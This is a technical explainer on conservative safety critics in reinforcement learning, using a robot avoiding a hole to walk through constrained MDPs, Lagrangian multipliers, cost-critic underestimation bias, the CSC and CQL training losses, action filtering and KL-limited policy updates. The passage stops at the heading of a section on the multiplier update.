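# Conservative safety critics: reinforcement learning that deliberately overestimates the risk of untried actions

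## What is a safety critic, and why make it overestimate risk?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Mistakes do little harm in a video game, but a walking robot can fall and break. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a proposed action in a given situation is to lead to a failure. A conservative safety critic is deliberately trained to overestimate that likelihood, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. The name comes from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, which introduced an algorithm called CSC.

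### A robot, a room and a hole

Suppose a robot must cross a room to reach a door, and there is a hole in the floor near the direct path. The state, s, is the robot's position and speed at a given moment. An action, a, is a motor command. The policy, π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually gives each action a probability, and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each step towards the door earns a reward. An episode is one attempt at the crossing, and the return is the total reward collected in it.

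The value function Q(s,a) is the return that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions that the policy might choose. The advantage of an action is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If a step to the left is worth 8 and the policy's average in that state is 6, the step has an advantage of 2, and training makes it more probable.

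Nobody gives the robot Q. A neural network, the critic, has to learn it from experience, and it does so through the Bellman update, which moves the estimate for one step towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the state the robot landed in, and a′ is the action its policy picks there. The critic therefore learns partly from its own earlier estimates, including their errors. The robot stores its past steps in a replay buffer, and training reuses them repeatedly. Methods that reuse old steps this way are called "off-policy" because much of the data comes from earlier versions of the policy. On-policy methods learn only from the current version's fresh attempts and need many more of them.

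### Failure as a separate cost

A designer can train the robot to avoid the hole by giving it a large negative reward for falling in. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then doesn't know how large the remaining risk is. A penalty of 50 might produce a robot that falls once in a thousand crossings or once in ten. Geibel and Wysotzki prefer to specify the acceptable risk directly and keep the harm separate from the reward.

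The standard way to formalise this is as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the environment gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. The agent must maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit, χ. For the robot, the cost is 1 when it falls into the hole and 0 otherwise, and a fall ends the episode.

With that choice, the expected total cost is the probability of failure. An episode can contain at most one fall, so its costs add up to either 1 or 0, and the expected value of such a total is the probability that it is 1. Setting χ = 0.03 therefore means that the robot may fall in at most 3% of its crossings. If the robot could climb out and fall again, the total cost would be the number of falls, and its average could exceed the probability of falling at all. The sum must also be undiscounted, because with γ = 0.99 a fall 50 steps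 ahead would count as only 0.61 of a fall.

A safety critic, also called a cost critic and written Q_C(s,a), is the same kind of function as Q, with cost in place of reward. Its Bellman update sets the estimate to 1 if the robot has failed, and otherwise to the discounted estimate for the next step. In practice, designers use a discount factor below 1. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Recovery RL* that the critic gives the true probability of a future violation only at a discount factor of 1, but they found that too high a factor spread high risk estimates across the whole space, making safe and unsafe places hard to tell apart.

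One of the critic's two uses is to veto actions. Before the robot moves, the program compares the proposed action's predicted risk with a threshold, ε, and looks for another action if the risk exceeds it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, tried this in a setting much like the room with the hole. Their agent faced a narrow bridge between two lava pits, with random disturbances to its movements. At a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round the pits, and at 0.2 it went straight between them.

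The critic's other use is in training the policy. A veto alone does not change the policy, so the robot would keep proposing the same step towards the hole. Adding the predicted risk to the policy update as a penalty makes risky proposals rarer.

### The Lagrangian method

How heavy should the penalty be? The usual answer is to let training find out. The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

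expected return − λ × (expected total cost − χ),

in which the multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and estimate its return and its cost.
2. Change the policy a little, in the direction that raises reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost was above χ and lower it if the cost was below, but never let it drop under zero.

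Papers often call such methods "primal-dual", after the alternation between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual one).

The method is simple and often works well in the end, but the robot can fall many times during training. In an invented example, the robot starts with λ = 0 and falls in 20% of its crossings, while the limit is 3%. If λ rises by the size of the violation, it gains 0.17 per cycle. Suppose that the short route past the hole saves so much time that a detour becomes the better choice only once λ reaches 3.4. That takes 20 cycles, and at 50 crossings per cycle the robot falls about 200 times first. The policy then needs more cycles to change course, and λ overshoots in the meantime. Once the falls stop, λ drops by 0.03 per cycle until the short route is the better choice again and the falls return.

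Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this behaviour to the update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which is a form of integral control, and a poorly tuned integral controller oscillates around its target. Proofs that the method converges have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues point out, this implies that training may pass through many constraint-violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. They added terms that respond to the current violation and its trend, which damped the oscillations considerably. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still report oscillations and frequent violations for both the classical method and the improved one.

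Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that even at the end of training, the guarantees typically hold only for a mixture of all the policies that training has passed through. Using the mixture would require storing every policy and drawing one at random for deployment. The constraint would then hold on average over the draw, but any single policy may violate it badly. Lu and colleagues prove guarantees for the final policy itself, but only for problems with a finite number of states and for policies built linearly on fixed features, not for deep networks. These guarantees also do not bound the number of falls during training.

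### Why an ordinary cost critic errs on the dangerous side

Both uses of a safety critic depend on its risk estimates, which tend to be too low for the actions the robot chooses based on them. Ordinary noise in the estimates is enough to cause this.

Suppose the robot stands near the edge and has three possible steps, each with a true risk of 10%. The critic's estimate for each step is off by five percentage points, upwards or downwards with equal chance and independently of the others, so each estimate is right on average. But training on the penalised objective steers the policy towards low estimated risk, so the robot takes whichever step has the lowest estimate. That estimate is 5% unless all three errors are upwards, which happens one time in eight. On average, the chosen step has an estimated risk of 6.25%, but its true risk is still 10%. With ten equally risky steps, the average estimate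 for the chosen step falls to 5.01%.

In symbols, for noise that averages zero,

E[ min over a of (Q_C(s,a) + noise) ] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s,a).

The inequality goes back to a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz about rewards, where choosing actions with high estimated values favors overestimates rather than underestimates. Overestimating a reward is often a mild problem, since the robot tries the promising route, finds it slow, and lowers its estimate. But if it underestimates the risk of falling into a hole, it corrects that estimate by falling in.

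The Bellman update then carries the error back to earlier steps. One step earlier, for example, the robot has three moves that lead to the same spot near the edge. None adds any risk, so the true risk of each is also 10%. But the critic learns their risk from its estimate for the move the policy would choose next, which averages 6.25%, and adds fresh noise. The lowest of the three new estimates averages 2.5%. A veto with a 5% threshold should reject all three moves, but it lets at least one through about three times in four.

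Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this account of the bias and add two reasons why it matters so much for cost. First, the replay buffer's data come from older policies, so the critic must often estimate the cost of actions that are rare or absent in the data, which makes its estimates noisier. Second, a reward critic can be useful despite large errors if it ranks actions correctly, but training compares a cost estimate with a fixed limit, χ. If the true cost is above χ and the estimate is below it, the multiplier goes down when it should go up. A version that updates the multiplier using costs measured over whole episodes avoids this second problem, though its policy can still favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

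Wu and colleagues also measured the effect. They took SAC-Lag, the Lagrangian version of a popular off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic, and paused at intervals during training to run the current policy for 100 test episodes. The average discounted cost of those episodes served as the true value. On the two tasks that they plotted, the critic's estimates lay well below it and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. They show the gap as curves and put no figure on it, so the result establishes the direction of the error more firmly than its usual size. (Their own remedy builds caution from the disagreement among several critics.)

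The results in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) make it less likely that off-policy learning alone causes the underestimation. Gao, Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison, with 1,000 episodes per true value, for the method of Stooke and colleagues and for constrained policy optimization (CPO), an on-policy method that uses no multiplier of this kind. The cost critics of both methods consistently underestimated cost across several environments. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) still lists underestimated cost as one of the two main obstacles to using off-policy methods safely, along with exploration that ignores cost.

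The critic is made to overestimate risk because some error is unavoidable, and an overestimate does less harm than an underestimate. An estimate that is too high makes the robot take an unnecessary detour, which reduces its reward and perhaps its learning, while one that is too low can put it in the hole. The argument is strongest for untried actions, because the replay buffer holds no outcome that could correct the critic there. However, Gao and colleagues observe that overestimation discourages exploration in general, so it helps near real danger but is a hindrance elsewhere.

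### Three papers in one month

Researchers used learned estimates of failure probability before the term "safety critic" existed. Geibel and Wysotzki had already defined the risk of taking a given action in a given state, and had noted that a variant of Q-learning could find the policy with the least risk. The current form of the idea dates from October 2020, when three papers described training deep networks to estimate this risk and using the estimates to intervene while the agent was still learning.

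Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, first trains the critic in a practice environment where failures do no harm, then uses it both as a veto and as a penalty while the agent learns a harder task. They worried that the critic would be too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. If the buffer contains data from an early random policy, the critic can rate even a careful step as dangerous because reckless steps followed it. They therefore trained the critic on behaviour it had already filtered. Their safety proof assumes that the critic is exactly correct and that the practice data cover everything the agent meets later. They left out-of-distribution actions, which the data do not cover, to future work.

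Recovery RL, a method by Thananjeyan and colleagues, also starts from recorded examples of failure. When the predicted risk is too high, a second policy takes over and steers the robot back to a safer state. The program trains two copies of the safety critic and uses the higher estimate, which makes it slightly cautious in general but not specifically about untried actions.

CSC needs only the 0/1 failure signal. It can use recorded data, but it needs neither a practice environment nor recorded failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures are therefore inevitable, since the robot has no other way to learn that the hole is dangerous. Starting without either also means that the robot must rely on its critic from the first episodes, when the critic has had almost no training data. To address this, they adapted conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from recorded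 data that Aviral Kumar, the second author of the CSC paper, had published with others earlier that year. CQL uses a penalty to lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. CSC reverses the sign of that penalty to raise the estimated risk of such actions, and it was the only one of the three to do so.

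## How does the training rule raise the estimated risk of untried actions?

The training rule for conservative safety critics (CSC) comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), whose agents learn entirely from recorded data. Such an agent never tries the actions whose rewards it overestimates, so it cannot correct those errors. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains the critic to underestimate rewards.

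### Guessing low about rewards

A critic learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its estimates are from their targets. Call the target for a recorded step y, so that y = r + γQ(s′,a′). The ordinary loss is half the average of (Q(s,a) − y)² over the recorded steps. The simplest version of CQL adds one term:

loss = α · E_π[Q] + ½ · E_data[(Q − y)²]

E_data is an average over the recorded steps. E_π is an average over the same recorded states, but with actions drawn from the policy π. The conservatism weight, α, sets how much the added term counts. Minimising this loss lowers the estimates for actions the policy proposes, while the squared error keeps each estimate near its target. The squared error has a stronger effect on actions that occur more often in the data, so the estimates fall for rare actions but barely change for common ones.

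Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, every estimate ends up at or below the true value. This is more pessimism than the agent needs, because policy training depends on the average estimate over the actions that the policy chooses. They therefore subtract a term for the recorded actions:

loss = α · (E_π[Q] − E_data[Q]) + ½ · E_data[(Q − y)²]

The subtracted term raises the estimates for recorded actions. Some individual estimates may now exceed their true values, but the average over the policy's own actions still does not exceed its true value.

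In tests on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the single-term version underestimated the policy's return by 151, 23 and 157 points on three sets of recorded data. A version with the subtracted term underestimated it by only 43, 11 and 7 points. The usual precaution, training several ordinary critics and using the lowest estimate, overestimated the return by more than 2,000 points on every dataset, even with 20 critics.

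### Reversing the sign

A cost is a negative reward, so a critic for rewards becomes a critic for costs if Q_C replaces −Q. A lower bound on the value of "minus the cost" is then an upper bound on the cost. Making this substitution in CQL's two-term loss gives the loss that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use for CSC:

loss = α · (−E_π[Q_C] + E_data[Q_C]) + ½ · E_data[(Q_C − y)²]

Here y is the safety critic's usual Bellman target, which is 1 after a failure and γQ_C(s′,a′) otherwise. The squared error is unchanged because squaring removes the sign, so only the two α terms have changed sign.

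One training step for the critic goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of past steps from the replay buffer.
2. For each state in the batch, draw a fresh action from the current policy.
3. Compute the target y for each recorded step.
4. Take the average estimated risk of the recorded actions, subtract the average estimated risk of the policy's actions, and multiply the result by α.
5. Add half the mean squared difference between the estimates and their targets, and adjust the critic's weights slightly to reduce the total.

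The policy term, −E_π[Q_C], raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy proposes, and the data term, E_data[Q_C], lowers it for actions in the buffer. The squared error keeps both estimates close to what happened. If α is 0, the rule reduces to the ordinary Bellman training that SQRL uses.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also interpret the α terms as an advantage. The difference E_π[Q_C] − E_data[Q_C] is how much riskier the current policy's actions look, on average, than the recorded ones. Training inflates this difference by Δ, the overestimate, and their bound on failures depends on Δ.

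### The effect on a single estimate

The exact effect is easiest to work out for a critic that is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Fix a state, and let π_b be the share of each action in the buffer for that state. An action with policy share π, buffer share π_b and estimate q contributes this much to the loss:

α(π_b − π)q + ½π_b(q − y)²

The contribution is smallest where its slope in q is zero, that is, where α(π_b − π) + π_b(q − y) = 0. Solving for q gives the new estimate:

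Q_C = y + α(π/π_b − 1)

The second part of this formula contains everything that CSC adds to an ordinary critic. The only property of an action that affects the shift is the ratio of the policy's share to the buffer's share.

Suppose the robot can take one of two steps at some point in the room. Both have a true risk of 0.02, and the targets are accurate. The buffer contains the familiar step 90% of the time, but the policy has changed and now chooses the two equally often. With α = 0.05:

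| | Familiar step | Rare step |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the buffer, π_b | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share in the policy, π | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, π/π_b | 0.56 | 5 |
| Shift, α(π/π_b − 1) | −0.022 | +0.2 |
| New estimate | about 0 | 0.22 |

The estimated risk of the rare step is now eleven times its true risk. For the familiar step, the formula gives −0.002, which is impossible for a probability but effectively means no risk.

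Over the policy's own choices, the average shift is 0.5 × (−0.022) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.089. This average can never be negative. Kumar and colleagues show why with a short rearrangement, which for costs reads:

average shift under π = α · Σ (π − π_b)² / π_b

The sum runs over the actions, and each term is a square divided by a positive number, so the total is positive unless the policy matches the buffer exactly. The shifts always cancel when weighted by the buffer's shares instead: 0.9 × (−0.022) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0. The rule therefore raises the average estimated risk of the new behaviour and leaves that of the recorded behaviour unchanged.

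The guarantee depends on averaging the data term over exactly the recorded actions. If a programmer used only actions from successful episodes, with shares ν instead of π_b, the shift would become α(π − ν)/π_b. For a policy halfway between ν and π_b, the average shift would be −(α/4) · Σ (ν − π_b)²/π_b, so the critic would underestimate that policy's risk.

### Which estimates rise and which fall

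The rule raises an action's estimated risk only if the policy chooses the action more often than it appears in the buffer, so it does not make every untried action look dangerous. If the policy picks an action 1% of the time and the action makes up 5% of the buffer, its estimated risk falls, even though the action is rare. An action that appears in neither the buffer nor the policy's proposals does not affect the loss. A table would leave that action's estimate at its starting value, while a neural network would estimate it from similar actions.

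The rule can also raise an estimate by more than it can lower it. The ratio π/π_b cannot go below 0, so a single update cannot push an estimate more than α below its target, but there is no such limit on how far it can rise. If the policy proposes an action that the buffer doesn't contain, no squared error holds the estimate down, and it rises until something else stops it. The possible fall is still considerable. With the α of 0.5 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues chose, an action with a true risk of 0.4 could be estimated as harmless.

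Such a fall is most likely for actions that the policy has recently learned to avoid. Suppose an early policy stepped towards the hole in 60% of its visits to some spot, and the current policy does so in 10%. The ratio is one sixth, so with α = 0.05 the estimated risk of the step drops by 0.042. If the true risk is 0.10, the estimate is 0.058.

The rule can reverse the ranking of two actions by risk. If the familiar step in the table led towards the hole, with a true risk of 0.10, and the rare step began a detour with a true risk of 0.02, the shifts would be the same as before, because they don't depend on the true risks. The estimates would then be 0.078 for the dangerous step and 0.22 for the safe one. The rule makes any departure from past behaviour look risky, including a departure towards safety. Kumar and colleagues prove the equivalent result for rewards, that a policy trained on CQL's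 estimates maximises its return minus a penalty for differing from the recorded behaviour.

In CSC the distortion should be temporary, because the agent keeps acting. As the robot takes the detour more often, the detour's share of the buffer grows, the ratio moves towards 1 and the shift shrinks. However, the robot is less likely to take the detour while the critic estimates its risk at 0.22. If the buffer holds mostly recent attempts, the ratio is close to 1 from the start, so there is little distortion but also little caution.

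The loss also covers only states in the buffer. This makes sense for learning from records, since the Bellman update never uses an estimate for a state outside them. But if a robot enters an unfamiliar corner of the room, the training rule hasn't deliberately raised its risk estimates there. The network extrapolates those estimates from the states in its training data.

### How the overestimate builds up

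The shift of 0.089 is the effect of one update. The next update computes its targets from the inflated estimates and adds another shift, so the overestimate for a state also includes overestimates from the states that follow it. Kumar and colleagues write the final total as α(I − γP)⁻¹ applied to the mismatch Σ(π − π_b)²/π_b in each state, where P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy. The term (I − γP)⁻¹ equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so it adds up the mismatches along the robot's future path and discounts the later ones.

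If every state had the gap in the example, the total would be

0.089 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.089 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 8.9

for γ = 0.99. As an estimate of a probability, this is meaningless. Episodes end, which cuts the sum short, but not by enough: a state only 20 steps from the end would still collect an overestimate of 1.6. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap Q_C at 1, and in this example the average estimate reaches the cap after about a dozen rounds of updating the whole table. A neural network moves by small steps and would take much longer, though the pressure on it has the same direction.

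Once the critic's estimates reach the cap, they are no longer a good measure of danger. If the program clips every estimate to 1 after each update, the familiar step settles at about 0.94 and the rare one at 1, although the true risk of both is 0.02. Clipping also reduces the overestimated advantage, Δ, from 0.089 to about 0.026, because the rare step's estimate can rise no further while the familiar one's catches up. Without a cap, Δ would stay at 0.089 however large the estimates became, because an offset that is equal for both steps cancels when one subtracts the average risk of the recorded actions from that of the policy's actions.

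The example is deliberately extreme, since a real buffer will not lag this far behind the policy in every state. But it shows that the same α can have almost no effect or saturate the critic, depending on γ and on how far the policy has moved from its data.

The rule also gives little protection at the opposite extreme, when the policy behaves much like the buffer. The explanation so far has assumed exact targets, but real targets are noisy because the buffer holds only a limited number of outcomes for each state. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound still holds if α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the noise. The α needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, but it grows without limit as the policy approaches the buffer's behaviour, because the mismatch that α multiplies goes to zero. The rule therefore does little to correct ordinary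 noise in the estimates for familiar actions. For example, if the buffer contains three possible steps about as often as the policy takes them, a robot that picks the step with the lowest estimated risk will still tend to pick one whose estimate is too low.

### From tables to neural networks

A neural network's estimates are linked, so raising the estimated risk of one step also raises it for similar steps and in similar places. The formula is therefore only a guide. Kumar and colleagues extend their bound to critics that are linear in fixed features, and to networks under a simplifying assumption that makes them behave almost linearly during training. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

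In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), Chen, Francis and colleagues tested the training rule separately from the rest of CSC. They used two small control problems for which the exact set of safe states can be derived mathematically. In one, a particle must stay within a stretch of line. In the other, a car moving at constant speed must steer to a target circle. They collected data with a random policy and trained critics to judge the best possible safety policy. Then they measured how well each critic separated safe from unsafe states.

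In Chen and colleagues' tests, CSC's rule overestimated risk as intended, but it consistently separated safe from unsafe states less well than the ordinary Bellman rule. This was true even with the best α they found, 0.01, which was the smallest they tried. Judging by the formula, the rule may have done worse because a random policy rarely takes the action that the best safety policy would take. This makes π/π_b large in safe and unsafe states alike, so the rule inflates the risk of both. The gap between policy and data was much wider here than in CSC's own training, where the buffer comes from earlier versions of the same policy, so the result is stronger evidence about using the rule on stale or random data than about CSC itself.

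### Drawing the alternative actions uniformly

The policy term need not use the policy. A programmer can draw the alternative actions uniformly from everything the robot is able to do. In the formula, the equal share u = 1/(number of actions) then replaces π:

Q_C = y + α(u/π_b − 1)

The first example cannot show the difference, because its policy happened to be uniform. Add a third step that the robot has seldom taken and that the policy ignores, and keep α at 0.05:

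| | Share in the buffer | Share in the policy | Shift, policy-sampled | Shift, uniformly sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar step | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Newly favoured step | 0.05 | 0.49 | +0.44 | +0.28 |
| Ignored step | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | +0.28 |

Uniform sampling comes much closer to treating untried actions as dangerous, because it raises the estimated risk of both rare steps equally, however likely the policy is to choose them. CSC's version mainly raises the estimated risk of the step the robot is about to take, and puts the risk of the other rare step slightly below its target value.

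Uniform sampling loses the guarantee about the average. Suppose the policy settles on the familiar step, taking it 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The average shift under the policy is then −0.025, so the critic underestimates the risk of the robot's actions on average. With policy sampling, the average shift would be +0.004, a slight overestimate.

The better choice depends partly on where the robot's candidate actions come from. If the robot only executes actions drawn from its policy, as in CSC, the policy-sampled penalty covers the actions that matter. Some agents instead have a policy that outputs a single action, and they find alternatives by adding random noise to it. The policy-sampled penalty would then directly raise the estimated risk of only one action per state, and would affect the alternatives only because the network tends to give similar actions similar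 estimates.

The best-known version of CQL samples alternative actions uniformly and replaces the plain average of their Q-values with a log-sum-exp, log Σ exp(Q), which is a smooth approximation to the maximum. This weights each alternative by exp(Q), so it penalizes most the actions with the highest estimated value. A reward-seeking policy would choose those actions next, so the program doesn't need to sample them from the policy. Estimating the sum from samples becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions. On a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, Kumar and colleagues found that drawing the alternatives from the previous policy made training more stable. On their larger mazes, however, the uniform version did far better, scoring 61.2 against 4.6 on one of them.

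The log-sum-exp needs care when Q stands for a cost. In the plain version, reversing the sign of α and replacing Q by −Q_C come to the same thing. With an exponential in the loss they do not. Reversing α alone weights the alternatives by exp(Q_C), and so adds most to the actions that already look most dangerous. To catch actions that look deceptively safe, the sign has to change inside the exponential as well, which gives this penalty:

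α · (log Σ exp(−Q_C) + E_data[Q_C])

The log-sum-exp adds most to the actions with the lowest estimated risk. But since a failure probability lies between 0 and 1, the largest weight on an action is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. Unless the program rescales the estimates first, the log-sum-exp therefore behaves much like uniform sampling.

Descriptions of CSC sometimes mix up these versions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say they reverse the sign in "Equation 2 of CQL(H)", the log-sum-exp version, but the loss they print has no log-sum-exp and samples from the policy. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls the log-sum-exp standard in CSC. The critic proposed there varies the penalty with its own uncertainty and uses a log-sum-exp of rescaled estimates over uniformly drawn actions.

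Bethell and colleagues argue that uniform sampling is more conservative than sampling from the policy. A policy that avoids danger rarely proposes high-cost actions, while uniform sampling draws them more often, and they give a theorem that this makes the penalty term in the loss larger. A larger penalty does not imply that the critic overestimates the risk of the robot's actual behaviour by more. The policy that settled on its familiar step is a counterexample for the plain uniform penalty.

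Bethell and colleagues also print their loss with the sign that CQL uses for rewards. Minimising it lowers the estimated cost of the randomly drawn actions and raises that of the recorded one. Their text describes the opposite aim, so the sign may be a misprint, but code that used the printed formula would make untried actions look safer.

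## How does the agent use the critic while it learns?

CSC uses its safety critic at two points: when the robot is about to move, and when the program updates the policy. Training runs in epochs, each a batch of episodes followed by a round of updates. In the algorithm that Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, one epoch goes as follows:

1. Compute the acceptance threshold, ε, from the failure rate in the previous epoch.
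2. In each state, draw an action from the policy and execute it if its estimated risk, Q_C(s,a), is at most ε. Otherwise draw again, up to 100 times.
3. If none of the 100 actions passes, stop drawing and execute an action anyway.
4. Store the step in the replay buffer with its reward and cost. A failure ends the episode.
5. After the last episode, record the share of episodes that ended in failure.
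6. Update the policy, then the critic, then the multiplier λ.

Because of this order, a fall changes the critic's estimates before the next epoch begins, but the cost penalty in the policy update still uses the critic from before the fall.

### A threshold that almost nothing can meet

The threshold depends on how much of the failure limit the robot used up in the previous epoch:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the previous epoch)

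Bharadhwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and, in their main comparison, χ to 0.03. This gives the following thresholds:

| Failure rate in the previous epoch | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.0007 |

The first epoch has no predecessor, so the program starts with an assumed failure rate of χ, which makes the threshold 0. After an epoch with a failure rate of 0.10, the threshold is negative, and no probability can be that low. With 33 or fewer episodes per epoch, a single fall makes the threshold negative, because 1/33 is more than 0.03.

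Lowering the threshold after a bad epoch makes sense, but even the highest value in the table is extremely strict. It requires an estimated chance of failure below about one in 3,000, while the constraint allows three in 100. The fixed thresholds that Srinivasan and colleagues tried on their lava bridge were much higher, at 0.05 and 0.2.

The factor 1 − γ is there because the formula was derived as a limit on added risk. With γ = 0.99, the discounted future is worth about 100 steps, so each step may use up about a hundredth of the remaining allowance. The quantity this should limit is the cost advantage, which is how much riskier an action is than the policy's average in that state. But the algorithm compares the threshold with Q_C, the whole risk of failing at any later time. Suppose the robot is somewhere with an unavoidable 2% risk. An action that adds nothing to it has a cost advantage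 of 0 and would pass a threshold of 0.0002 on added risk, but its Q_C is 100 times too high. (The stricter check still serves the proof of the bound on failures, since an action's advantage can't exceed its total risk.)

The training rule makes the threshold even harder to meet for actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the buffer. For a table-based critic, the rule shifts each risk estimate by α(π/π_b − 1), and CSC sets α to 0.5. If the policy chooses an action 1% more often than it appears in the buffer, the action's estimated risk rises by 0.005, more than 16 times the highest possible threshold. If the policy chooses an action 10% less often, its estimate falls by 0.05, so an action with a true risk of 5% can pass. If the program allows estimates below 0, such an action can even pass a negative threshold.

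Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They stop at 100 draws because, if the critic greatly overestimated risk, no action would pass and the program would keep drawing forever. They concede that this breaks their guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

### Choosing the least risky of 100 actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't specify which action the robot takes when none of the 100 passes. If it took the last one drawn, the filter would have no effect in those cases. It would be more useful to take the action with the lowest estimated risk, as Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, does. The filter would still veto nothing most of the time, but it would select the safest-looking of 100 proposals.

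Choosing the best of 100 proposed actions can prevent many falls if the policy proposes something safe. If 5% of its proposals lead away from the hole, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 will. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%. The filter is therefore most useful while the policy still proposes varied actions, and it can do little once nearly all the proposals are dangerous. It also depends on the critic's ranking, which is close to random in the first epoch.

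Taking the lowest of 100 estimates also strengthens the bias towards underestimated risks. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the lowest of 100 estimates for equally risky actions is about five points too low on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because a neural network gives similar actions similar errors. With an ordinary critic, the filter could therefore choose an unfamiliar action that only looks safe. This is the best argument for inflating the risk estimates of unfamiliar actions.

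However, inflation and filtering can reinforce each other's mistakes. In the earlier example of two equally safe steps, the critic estimated the risk of the familiar step at about 0 and the rare one at 0.22. Without a filter, the robot takes the rare step half the time. With a filter that falls back on the lowest estimate, it takes the rare step only if all 100 draws are that step, a chance of less than one in 10³⁰. The rare step then stays out of the buffer, so its estimate stays high. In the variant where the familiar step led towards the hole, the critic estimated its risk at 0.078 and the rare step's at 0.22, so the filter would choose the dangerous step almost every time. The effect should be weaker in practice, because real actions are usually continuous and a real buffer is more up to date.

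SQRL's fixed threshold is high enough to work as a veto. The program draws several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none pass, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode. In the practice phase, SQRL looks for actions just under the threshold, because the critic learns the most from them about where the danger begins.

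### Updating the policy

After the episodes, the program changes the policy to favour actions with a high combined advantage,

A_R(s,a) − (λ / (1 − γ)) · Â_C(s,a),

where A_R is the reward advantage and Â_C is the cost advantage according to the conservative critic. The program estimates A_R from the rewards in the latest episodes and a separate critic for reward. Lagrangian methods in general use this kind of combination: Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives it as A_R − λA_C. CSC puts the overestimated advantage in place of the ordinary one, and dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the weight on cost by 100.

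In the example with two equally safe steps, the policy's average estimated risk is about 0.11, so the rare step has a cost advantage of +0.11 and the familiar one −0.11. Suppose the rare step also has a reward advantage of +1 and the familiar one −1. If λ is 0.05, the weight on cost is 5 and the rare step's combined advantage is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the update makes it more common. If λ is 0.1, the weight is 10 and the combined advantage is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the update makes the rare step rarer even though it is no more dangerous than the familiar one.

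If the critic overestimates the risk of every action in a state by the same amount, the error cancels out of the advantage and does not affect this update. It could still make the filter reject all 100 actions, but it would not change which one looked safest.

The program also limits how much the policy can change in one update. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. The average divergence over the visited states can be at most δ, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues set to 0.01. A robot that takes a step 50% of the time could take it about 57% of the time after one update, and would need about seven updates to reach 90%.

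The limit on policy changes is needed because the advantages describe states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would take the robot to states where those estimates are of little use for predicting reward or risk. Small changes keep the estimates roughly valid, and the bound on failures depends on this.

To choose the step, the program approximates the KL divergence using the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to the policy's parameters. It multiplies the gradient of the objective by the inverse of F, which shortens the step in directions that would change the robot's behaviour most. (The printed formula for the step's length has F where its inverse should be, which looks like a misprint.) Because the approximation can be wrong, the program then runs a line search. It starts with 0.7 of the calculated step, checks the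 actual divergence, and shortens the step if the divergence exceeds δ. If 20 attempts fail, it keeps the old policy.

This search checks only the size of the change, not whether the new policy meets the failure limit, so CSC relies on λ to enforce that limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead approximates the cost constraint with a linear function and solves for a step that satisfies it.

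The filter also biases the update unless the program corrects for it. The gradient formula averages over actions drawn from the policy, but the filter has changed which actions the robot took.

### The sign of the multiplier update

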